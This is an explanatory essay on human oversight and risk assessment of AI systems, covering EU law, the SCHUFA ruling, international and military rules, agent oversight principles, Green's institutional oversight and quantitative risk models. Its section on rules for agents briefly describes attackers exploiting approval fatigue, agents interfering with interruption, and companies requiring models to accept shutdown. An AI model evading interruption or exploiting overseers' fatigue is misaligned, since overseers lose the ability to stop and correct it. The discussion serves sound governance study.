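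The legislators use the regulation's preamble to defend the delay. They say compliance became more burdensome than expected because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply are late, and so are the national authorities meant to supervise providers. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU only gave itself more time. People who think the Act demands too little object that applicants and employees must go without its protection for another sixteen months while organisations keep deploying these systems.

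The official defence of the delay is convincing for providers, because a company can reasonably ask what counts as adequate accuracy or an adequate stop function before it redesigns a product. It is much less convincing for deployers. A city does not need a European technical standard to appoint a competent overseer, suspend a dangerous system or list the people that system could harm. Legislators could have postponed Articles 9 and 14 and kept most of Articles 26 and 27 on schedule.

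They also softened some duties. Providers and deployers must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The separate requirement that overseers be competent remains. The Commission may limit specific requirements, including those on risk management and oversight, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. A deployer can also reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but a city that copies too much may overlook harms that have little to do with data, such as the distress of an unannounced home visit.

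### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law in force since May 2018, already applies to many of these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

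Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities therefore advise that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This advice still leaves a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

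The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that gap on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

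The Court disagreed and held that calculating a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation, and that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score also significantly affected the applicant, since the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court added that the opposite reading would leave people unprotected, because SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22 for having made no decision, while the lender, which did make one, could not explain a score it had not calculated.

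After this ruling, an organisation cannot rely on simply having a human at the end of the process. The ruling might have covered Smart Check if caseworkers had almost always followed its flags and a court had accepted that an investigation affects people as significantly as a refused loan. Even then, a law authorising the system could have made it lawful.

The Court did not specify how strongly someone must rely on a score. A bank employee who agrees with the software in 95 cases out of 100 may be copying it, or may have judged each case independently and reached the same answer. Telling these apart requires knowing what the employee would have decided without the score, or with a different one, and few organisations collect that information.

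The ruling also lets organisations decide whether to deploy such systems in general. A bank may use automated scores for millions of people if its use of them fits one of the exceptions and it provides the safeguards. Article 22 protects each person separately, so it does little about harm that becomes visible only when all the cases are viewed together.

### Texts outside EU law

Outside EU legislation, the instruments range from a voluntary agreement between employers and unions to a national statute. The main European employers' organisations and the European Trade Union Confederation signed the oldest one compared here, the *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, in June 2020. An expert committee under China's science ministry issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* in September 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation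 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that November. None of the three carries legal penalties.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, before it takes effect. It then binds only the states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed it.

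The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It governs *high-impact AI* in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to private companies.

| Text | What humans must be able to do | Who bears the duty | Does it reach the choice to deploy? |
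|---|---|---|---|
| European social partners (2020) | Keep control of machines at work; ask for human intervention in personnel decisions and contest them | Employers and unions, through their national organisations | Yes, through joint discussion of new technology |
| UNESCO (2021) | Make the final decision where the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death | Member states, without legal force | Yes, since handing over control remains a human decision |
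| China's ethical norms (2021) | Refuse an AI service, leave it, or suspend the system at any time | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Partly, through the individual's right to refuse |
| Council of Europe (2024) | Oversee systems in a way that suits the context and risk; challenge decisions that affect human rights | States that ratify | Yes, since states must consider bans and moratoriums |
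| US memorandum (2025) | Intervene in high-impact uses; appeal against their results | Federal agencies | Yes, through assessment beforehand and a duty to stop |
| South Korea (2026) | Manage and supervise high-impact AI | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Hardly |

UNESCO's member states came closest to the idea of human command. They accepted that people may sometimes hand control to an AI system because it works better, but insisted that people make that choice and remain responsible for it. They also defined human oversight to include "inclusive public oversight" as well as individual supervision. However, governments can endorse these principles without acting on them.

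The US memorandum has more force but a narrower scope. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on the public and cost. Someone other than the developers must review the assessment, and an official must accept the risk. An agency that cannot meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system. This is close to the arrangement that the argument from responsibility supports, because a named person makes an informed decision. However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive requirements, and the memorandum does not bind private companies or cover national security systems.

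Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on AI in government, but doubts that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability. This criticism applies less to the federal memorandum, which also requires assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. It would apply fully to a state that copied only the memorandum's requirement for human review.

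South Korea's law is binding but requires less. A company that offers high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risks, explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange for people to supervise the system and keep records. It must also determine in advance whether its product counts as high-impact. But it only has to make an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the Act encourages public bodies to prefer products that have had such an assessment. A company that lacks human supervision first receives an order to correct this and risks a fine only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), a trivial sum for a large technology company.

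The Chinese norms give individuals the broadest formal rights, including a right to suspend an AI system at any time. This makes sense for a chatbot, but much less for a system that serves a whole city, because one resident cannot switch it off for everyone. The norms do not specify who may exercise the right in that case.

The European employers and unions paid most attention to the people who work with AI systems. They agreed that a risk assessment should cover psychological safety and mental fatigue as well as physical injury, and they set out a cycle in which management and workers jointly examine a technology, agree on what to do, and review the results. The EESC had wanted workers to have this kind of influence, but the agreement gives them no veto. Its effect depends on what national organisations negotiate.

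### Weapons

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention leave out national defence, so military AI has its own rules. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but the directive does not require a person to approve every target.

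This rule governs deployment more directly than most civilian laws do. Simpson and Müller's argument supports it, since they locate responsibility in the decision to entrust a weapon with a dangerous task. But the word "appropriate" is vague, and the officials who judge whether human control is sufficient belong to the organisation that wants the weapon.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and provides no means of verification. It also leaves room for AI in the systems that detect an attack and advise the president, so a leader could formally make the decision while having only ten minutes to act on a machine's warning.

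### Rules for agents

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes. It concludes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. Its principle on human oversight calls for people to make decisions at points defined in advance, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. For instance, an agent might sort a company's invoices freely but have to wait for approval before paying one.

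Between those points, people can monitor the agent as it runs, review its actions in batches, or use other AI systems to help them watch it. The principle also includes *graduated autonomy*, under which an agent that has proved reliable needs approval less often. Developers have to build a way for the agent to pause and ask, and deployers choose which kinds of oversight to use. When agents pass work to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating system should keep the whole chain under oversight.

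Users who see too many approval requests begin to approve them without reading, which Bengio and colleagues give as a practical reason for asking less often. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of this *approval fatigue*. An attacker could exploit it by flooding a person with harmless requests before a dangerous one. Graduated autonomy reduces the number of requests, but it is risky because an agent can earn trust on routine work and then meet a situation unlike any in its record. It seems wise to relax approval only for the kinds of action on which the agent has been tested, and to keep it for any action that can't be undone.

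A separate principle covers *interruptibility*, the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions without the agent being able to interfere. Official guidance in several countries includes similar measures. A Chinese framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems, and Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends that the emergency stop run separately from the agent. The Consensus has no legal force. Its principles for agents cover malfunction and misuse, but not an agent that works as its engineers built it and effectively pursues bad goals.

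Companies have also begun to write human control into rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

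OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) sets out faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, followed by harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. They should do so within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI says it is relying more on values because capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

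These two documents take different approaches. A model that fails rather than breaks a rule is easier to predict, but it is only as good as the rule. Interpreting what people want lets a model handle unforeseen cases, though it can also misjudge what they want. Either way, the company writes the rules for its model and decides for itself whether the model follows them well enough to release. The rules help the model's users stay in control of it, but they give no say to a tenant whose landlord uses it to screen applicants, or to an employee whose manager has replaced a colleague with it.

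### Green's case for institutional oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks much of this regulation rests on a mistake. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he collected 41 such policies, including legislation, official guidance and court rulings. He sorted them into three approaches according to what they expected of the human.

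Some policies, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that a human keep discretion, for example by allowing a judge to see a defendant's risk score provided the judge is free to disagree with it. Others, such as Article 14 of the AI Act, require "meaningful" human involvement, typically by overseers who understand the system and have the authority to overrule it.

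Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. A restriction on fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding a token human. Human discretion helps only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and the research he reviews suggests they are bad at this. Training and explanations, the usual ways to make human involvement meaningful, have not reliably solved the problem.

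The second flaw follows from the first, because a policy with an ineffective safeguard makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. The agency and the supplier can both answer every criticism by pointing out that a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. On this view, requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off than having no requirement, because without it the agency might have had to defend the algorithm itself.

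Green therefore proposes moving from human oversight to *institutional oversight*, in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm must first explain in writing why it is appropriate for an algorithm to influence the decision. If it plans to rely on human overseers, it must provide evidence that people can do that job. The public or its representatives then review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve.

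The proposal fixes the main defect of Article 27, which requires deployers to describe their oversight arrangements but not to show that they work or get anyone's permission. It also reverses the burden of proof, which now usually falls on critics. Once an algorithm is in use, they have to show that it does harm, often without access to the code or the results.

Green's second stage is less secure than his first. A public review can become a formality, particularly when the agency controls the information and few people have time to read a technical file. Like an election, it also does little to protect benefit applicants and other minorities. A small town with dozens of modest programs could not put each through a full public review, so someone would have to decide which ones deserve it.

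The strongest evidence against Amsterdam's Smart Check came from the pilot on real residents. An agency that had to prove its case fully before any use could not have run that pilot, but letting agencies run pilots freely would expose people to unproven systems. Green's scheme would therefore need a middle step, in which the public approves a short trial with a fixed end date and agrees beforehand on the results that would end the project. With that step, the Participation Council's objection would have been part of a binding decision.

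## How an assessment of technical, social and economic risks is carried out

Before an agency can justify an algorithm in the way Green proposes, it has to find out how the algorithm would affect people. Suppose a city's housing office is considering a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears, eviction notices and complaints. Engineers can test whether the chatbot gives the correct deadline for contesting an eviction, but that test won't show whether a frightened tenant would understand the answer, or whether the office would close its telephone line once the chatbot was running.

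### Why testing the model is not enough

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, take a *sociotechnical* approach, which treats a technology, its users, the organisation around it and the people it affects as one system. The group, from Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers:

- *Capability* covers the model and its parts in isolation, including its outputs and training data. For the housing chatbot, engineers would measure how often it gets a deadline wrong in each language that tenants speak.
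- *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use the system. Researchers would watch whether tenants believe a wrong answer, and whether the chatbot works as well for older tenants as for younger ones.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The city would look at whether more tenants lose their homes, and whether clerks lose their jobs.

The main example is misinformation. A capability test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether they deceive anyone depends on who reads them and whether the application labels them as machine-made. Any damage to public knowledge depends on further conditions, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

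The approach comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine each component for ways it could fail and then add up the results. That older method worked for hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because harm can arise even when every component does its job. For example, the chatbot might correctly advise a tenant to phone the office about an unusual case, but managers might have reasonably closed the phone line because the chatbot answers most questions. The tenant then misses the deadline.

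In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of. Most tested capability, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Some were also poor measures of the harm they were meant to test. One test for stereotyping used associations between words, but some of its word pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

Later work has kept the three layers and added to them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), on disagreement among the people who label training data, adopts them unchanged. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) points to another gap, because few methods examine both how people built a system and what resulted, and most serve mainly technical staff.

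An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, argues that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay therefore recommends starting from the harm and working back to every place where someone could prevent it. Some of these places may lie in a profession's training or an office's procedures rather than in the model.

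It also uses the car industry's idea of "ordinary abuse", which requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse even if the contract forbids it. For example, chatbot developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can become less effective in long conversations, which users do have. By this standard, the housing office could not excuse a wrong deadline by pointing to a notice that tenants shouldn't rely on the chatbot for legal advice.

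Capability tests are still the easiest way to reject a bad system early. If the chatbot gets one deadline in ten wrong, the office can reject it without studying tenants' trust. But a good result only justifies going on to the other two layers.

### Four procedures and their current versions

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers public bodies and companies voluntary guidance on risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the system's context, engagement with the people it may affect, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The April 2026 edition added lists of risk factors and possible harms. The Council planned to produce detailed materials later in 2026 on engaging affected people and dividing responsibilities.

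In the United States, the main text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from NIST, the federal standards agency. It is also voluntary, and it divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities throughout the organisation. *Map* establishes a system's purpose and setting, *measure* analyses its risks, and *manage* covers what the organisation does about them.

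In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST was still revising it in August 2026. Organisations will remain free to study these subjects, but the revised text would no longer prompt them to. A change of government can therefore narrow what assessors look for, and in this case they could leave out misinformation, the harm that Weidinger and colleagues chose as their main example.

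The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), deals mostly with how to organise an assessment. It covers when to do one, who is responsible, which uses count as sensitive or restricted, and how to record and approve the result. BSI's *Information technology* (2025), the catalogue entry for the British edition, mentions a template and a classification of harms and benefits. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* describes it as a process standard that does not require certification, so an organisation can adopt it without an outside body checking the result. The 2025 edition of the standard was still the latest in June 2026.

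The newest of the four is the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026 for public sector teams. It contains a workbook and well over a hundred questions in nine categories, including finance, security, fairness, redress, and risks to people and the environment.

The procedures differ most over whose harm they count. The UK toolkit defines a risk as a future event that affects "your objectives", meaning the organisation's. The Council of Europe starts from harm to the people affected, and ISO/IEC from effects on individuals and societies. NIST includes harm to organisations as well as to individuals and society. A careful team using the UK toolkit would still find most of the same harms, because its questions cover discrimination and well-being. The difference matters when someone has to decide how much risk to accept.

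### Questions at each step

NIST does not regard its actions as a checklist or necessarily as an ordered set of steps, and the Council of Europe lets organisations change the order or use only parts of HUDERIA. But the procedures cover much of the same ground. For the housing chatbot, the common steps lead to questions like these, with the data that could answer them in brackets:

| Step | Technical | Social | Economic |
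|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and alternatives | Would a searchable web page answer as well? (accuracy of both on past enquiries) | Why do tenants contact the office? (call records, interviews) | Would two more clerks cost less? (full running costs of each option) |
| Context | Which languages and types of tenancy must it handle? (past enquiries) | Do tenants trust the office? (survey) | Who else gives free housing advice? (capacity of local advice centres) |
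| People affected | For whom does it make more errors? (tests by language and dialect) | Who cannot use a chatbot? (figures on internet access and disability) | Whose work would change? (staffing plans) |
| Possible harms | Can it invent a deadline? (tests that try to make it fail) | Would tenants believe it? (experiment with volunteers) | Could they lose money or a home? (past cases of missed deadlines) |
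| Severity and likelihood | How often is the deadline wrong? (error rate on realistic questions) | How many people act on a wrong answer? (follow-up of a small trial) | What does an eviction cost a household? (rents, moving costs, lost earnings) |
| Measures | Do errors fall if it only quotes official notices? (repeat test) | Can tenants easily reach a person? (waiting times in the trial) | What does a staffed phone line cost? (staff hours) |
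| Remaining risk | Which errors persist? (results after the changes) | Which groups still fare worse? (trial results by group) | Who would pay for the losses? (contract and insurance terms) |
| Decision | Did the office test the version it will use? (version records) | Do tenants' representatives object? (consultation record) | Do the savings exceed the cost of the safeguards? (revised budget) |
| Monitoring | Did the last update change the error rate? (monthly retest) | Are more tenants missing deadlines? (court records, complaints) | Did the office cut more staff than planned? (payroll) |

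### Purpose, context and people

An assessment should begin before anyone chooses a product. If tenants mostly call because the eviction notices are confusing, clearer notices may help more than a chatbot. The Council of Europe's "zero questions" for this stage cover whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data is good enough, whether the effects would fall evenly on different groups, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. NIST's *Manage* also has organisations decide whether to proceed with developing or deploying a system, because AI may not be the right solution. NIST wants a broad set of interested parties to inform that decision.

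A fair assessment compares the chatbot with the service the office provides now. Clerks also give wrong deadlines, and some tenants give up before anyone answers the phone. The Council of Europe draws attention to *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to the existing situation. The comparison may favour the chatbot, but the office can only know that if it has measured how well its clerks perform, and it may never have done so.

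The context includes the law, any history of discrimination in the sector, the model's known limits and the training of the people who will use it. NIST also has organisations record a system's purposes, the relevant laws and norms, and the settings where they will use it. In HUDERIA, a *risk factor* is a condition associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes that harm. One risk factor is the size of the deployment, and the Council's examples range from a charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence to an identity platform that controls access to social protection for more than 50 million people.

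The Council of Europe advises organisations to identify who could be affected by looking for people who face the greatest risk and have the least influence over the system. Assessors should also consider how their own background limits what they notice. A team whose members have never been behind with the rent may not realise that some tenants who fall behind stop opening letters.

Consulting tenants can correct this, but under HUDERIA consultation is optional and the organisation chooses its form. Weidinger and colleagues warn that consultation takes up participants' time and that recording their sensitive traits can put them at risk. The office could pay tenants for their time and collect only the personal details it needs to compare results between groups.

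### Harms and their severity

"Misinformation" is too vague for an office to assess. A more useful description is that the chatbot gives a tenant an outdated deadline for contesting an eviction, the tenant believes it, and the tenant loses the chance to contest. The office can study each step separately. Engineers can measure how often the deadline is wrong, researchers can test whether volunteers notice, and the office can use court records to find out what happens to people who respond late. The office can also see where the sequence could be interrupted, for instance by printing the deadline in large type on the eviction notice.

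The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has the most detailed list of economic effects, including the share of jobs a department cuts, hours of retraining per employee, extra costs to citizens, and higher spending on unemployment benefits compared with tax revenue from AI-driven growth. It also lists the loss of skills that staff would need to return to manual work, which it treats as impossible to quantify. Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require such a broad assessment, and not every item suits a single project. For example, a housing office can count the clerks its chatbot replaces but cannot detect the chatbot's effect on national tax revenue.

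The Council of Europe judges the severity of a harm separately from its likelihood, using scale, scope and reversibility. *Scale* is how serious the harm is for each person, *scope* is how many people suffer it and for how long, and *reversibility* is how far they could be restored to their earlier situation. An eviction, for example, may be easy to reverse for a young tenant with savings but nearly impossible for an elderly tenant who moves into a care home.

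The Council advises assessors to consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, because an assessor who looked only at total harm could overlook a few people who suffer badly. For democracy and the rule of law, it gives more weight to effects that are widespread and long-lasting. It does not specify how to combine these judgements, though many organisations turn them into scores.

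### Measures and the decision

HUDERIA ranks the possible responses to a harm. Avoiding it is best, followed by reducing it, restoring the people affected to their earlier situation and, as a last resort, compensating them. The UK toolkit lists avoidance, limitation, transfer and acceptance without ranking them in this way. A *transfer* moves some of the risk to a third party that can manage it better, such as a supplier with more expertise.

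But one way the toolkit suggests transferring risk is to tell users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk and are responsible for checking them. This moves the blame without reducing the harm. Tenants ask a chatbot about eviction law because they don't know the law, so they can't check the answer. Elish's moral crumple zone would then extend from the employee to the public. HUDERIA's ranking is a better guide here, because it puts preventing the loss first. The office could, for example, have the chatbot pass every question about evictions to a clerk.

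Some risk remains after the measures, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. In the UK toolkit, teams compare it with the organisation's *risk appetite*, the amount of risk it is willing to take, which the department's board should ideally approve. The toolkit gives five example levels, from "averse" to "eager". At the "eager" level, a department would consider a project with a high risk of unfair discrimination if it could bring exceptional benefits and the department took appropriate steps to reduce the risk. (Equality law would still apply.)

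The Council of Europe also has organisations weigh benefits against risks, but it adds a separate test of whether the use is compatible with human rights. A system that fails this test should not go ahead, however large its benefits. This seems the better rule, because shorter queues for most tenants do not justify misleading a few into losing their homes. However, it settles fewer cases than it appears to, because people often disagree about what human rights require, and the decision then depends on weighing benefits against risks again.

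The UK toolkit recommends naming an individual who is ultimately accountable for the system, and having people outside the project team test it, partly to counter the feeling that a team has spent too much to stop. For the same reason, someone other than the project's manager should sign the decision. The signatory also needs to know what the assessment left out. NIST advises organisations to document the risks they will not measure and justify each omission. If the office never tested the chatbot with tenants who speak little English, it should record that next to the signature line.

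### Monitoring and withdrawal

Systemic effects mostly appear after deployment, when changing the system is harder. Weidinger and colleagues relate this to Collingridge's dilemma, in which later evaluation of a technology is more accurate but has less influence on it. They recommend evaluating at several points and being ready to suspend a system that is already in use.

The Council of Europe advises organisations to keep reviewing a system until they retire it. Another review is needed when the model is updated, the law changes, or the population using the system changes. The tests also need to change, because developers tend to improve whatever a frequent test measures. If the supplier knows the housing office's fifty test questions, the chatbot may soon answer them perfectly without improving on any others.

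An office should set the conditions for withdrawal before the launch, when nobody has a success to defend. It might decide that the chatbot will stop answering questions about evictions if a monthly sample contains even one wrong deadline, and that the office will close it altogether if more tenants miss deadlines for two months in a row. The second condition is deliberately crude. Tenants might miss deadlines for other reasons, but the office can investigate while clerks answer the questions.

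The UK toolkit recommends procedures for bypassing or deactivating a system, with a backup that keeps the service running. If a chatbot has replaced a phone service, that backup requires clerks, and an office that has dismissed them may be unable to switch off the chatbot even when it knows the chatbot is faulty. A staffing decision can therefore remove human command of a system even though engineers built a switch to protect it.

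It is also unsettled who should notice a problem first. The supplier may change the model without telling the office, and the office may receive complaints that never reach the supplier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the bulletin's term for such systems.) Until that is settled, the contract can require the supplier to announce updates and report known faults.

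### Is a broader assessment better?

The chatbot example alone produced 27 questions, several of which require a survey or an experiment that a small town may have nobody to run. Delay also harms people if the system is good. Tenants who work during office hours might benefit from a chatbot that answers at night, but they go without it while the city studies its effect on advice centres. Digital Watch reported from a 2025 session that work on HUDERIA aims to make it usable by small companies and municipalities through training and shared libraries. This would make the right questions easier to find, but the town would still have to collect its own answers.

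A broad assessment can also hide the main danger. The risk that the chatbot gives a wrong eviction deadline could appear on page 40 of a report, between its electricity use and its effect on staff morale, with equal space for each. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research by Kenneth Bamberger which found that company routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. A long form that covers everything suits such routines, because staff can complete it without anyone deciding what matters. One remedy is to state the worst plausible harm in one sentence on the first page and name the person responsible for preventing it.

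The most serious objection is that broad assessments mix facts with value choices. How often the chatbot gives a wrong deadline is a fact, but whether that is too often is a value choice that a form can make look like a measurement. The UK toolkit's example scale rates an extra cost to citizens of less than £1,000 as "negligible", without specifying whether this is per person. If it is, a £900 loss would count as negligible even for a tenant in arrears, for whom it could be more than a month's rent.

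Narrow assessments also involve value choices, such as the decision to measure only accuracy, but these are less visible. Weidinger and colleagues describe how tests of bias in text came to focus on associations between gender and occupation, and how researchers then applied the same focus to images. Age, religion, disability and social class received much less attention, though nobody had shown that they mattered less. It is better for assessors to report what they found and how certain they are, and to record separately who judged the risk acceptable and why. Weidinger and colleagues want thresholds for acceptable risk to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

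Proportionate screening is a good answer to the objection about time. It means asking a few questions about every system and studying only the serious risks in depth. In HUDERIA, an organisation can stop after the context analysis if harm is unlikely or insignificant, or if it has already decided against the system. The US bank regulator, the OCC (2026), includes risk tiers in its framework for examining how banks use "Super Intelligence". The UK toolkit suggests keeping an application's scope narrow because this makes its benefits and risks easier to map. If the housing chatbot gave only opening hours and the status of repairs, a morning's screening might be enough. If it answers questions about evictions, the office should spend most of its effort on the risk of wrong deadlines and very little on electricity use.

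The screening should therefore cover a broad range of risks, since this takes little work at that stage, but the full study usually should not. Different institutions should also cover different risks. The Knight essay recommends that deployers assess their own uses of AI and not systemic risks, which fits the limits of a housing office. But governments cannot add up the contributions of individual offices to systemic risks without figures from each one, so an office should at least publish how many jobs it cuts and how many people it turns away.

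A weakness of screening is that it happens when the organisation knows least about the system and is often most enthusiastic about it. A team that wants its project approved can describe the chatbot as a simple information service, pass the screening, and let it answer legal questions six months later. The city can guard against this by repeating the screening whenever the purpose changes and by having someone outside the team recheck a random sample of the systems that passed as low-risk.

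## Scores, scenarios and numbers in risk assessment

An organisation screening its systems has to tell large risks from small ones, and most organisations use numbers for this. Some numbers come from counting cases, and others are points that somebody assigned to answers on a form. The two kinds can look the same in a finished assessment.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published the standard definition of risk in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). To describe a risk, they ask what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One set of answers is a *triplet*, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write it like this:

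*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *n*

*R* is the risk, and *n* is the number of scenarios on the list. For scenario *i*, *sᵢ* describes what happens, *fᵢ* is how likely it is, and *cᵢ* is the harm that follows. The harm can take several forms, each with its own probability. In one scenario for the housing chatbot, a tenant believes a wrong deadline. The likelihood might be three tenants a year, and the harm ranges from an anxious phone call to an eviction.

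Many risk assessment forms multiply likelihood by consequence to get a single number. Kaplan and Garrick objected that this equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 evictions and the certainty of one eviction both come to one expected eviction, but a city can rehouse one family and probably can't rehouse 1,000 at once. Recording each scenario with its likelihood and consequence as a separate triplet preserves that difference.

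The list of scenarios is never complete, so Kaplan and Garrick also proposed an entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Their likelihood is very hard to estimate, but leaving out the entry amounts to setting that likelihood at zero.

### A fraud model and 100,000 claimants

Suppose a benefit office pays 100,000 claimants, and 1% of them commit fraud. A model catches 80% of the 1,000 fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claimants. Reviewers spend 20 minutes on each flagged file and can overturn the flag. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct flag.

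| | Reviewers overturn 60% of wrong flags | Reviewers overturn 20% of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong flags before review | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Honest people still accused after review | 1,980 | 3,960 |
| Honest people accused per fraudster caught | 2.5 | about 5 |
| Hours of review | about 1,917 | about 1,917 |

Only 800 of the model's 5,750 flags are correct, or roughly one in seven, even though it classifies about 95% of claimants correctly. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A program that flagged nobody would classify 99% of claimants correctly but catch no fraud.

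The number of honest people who remain accused depends heavily on the reviewers. It is twice as high with the weaker group as with the stronger one. To make up for that, the developers would have to halve the model's error rate among honest claimants, from 5% to 2.5%.

The review takes little more than a year's work for one full-time employee whether or not it catches errors, so an office that looks only at its staff budget won't notice the difference. Leaving aside what the claimants lose, suppose that each wrong accusation later takes the office six hours of investigation and appeals. The stronger reviewers then leave 11,880 hours of avoidable work and the weaker ones 23,760. Doubling the review time to 40 minutes a file would add 1,917 hours, but it would save about as much time later if the weaker reviewers then overturned about 27% of wrong flags instead of 20%.

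Real reviewers also overturn some correct flags. If they overturned one in ten, 80 of the 800 fraudsters would be cleared.

### A variable for people and organisations

Flehmig and colleagues think that the standard formula makes it easy to overlook people and organisations, so they add a variable:

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*sᵢ*, *fᵢ*, *cᵢ*⟩}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *n*

*STA*, or *socio-technical alignment*, measures how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation's processes fit together. Its value is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 reduces the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 increases it. The value depends on whether operators can learn what the system does and where its limits are, whether they are competent and trust the system to the right degree, and whether the organisation trains them well and takes safety seriously. A weakness in any of these raises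 the value.

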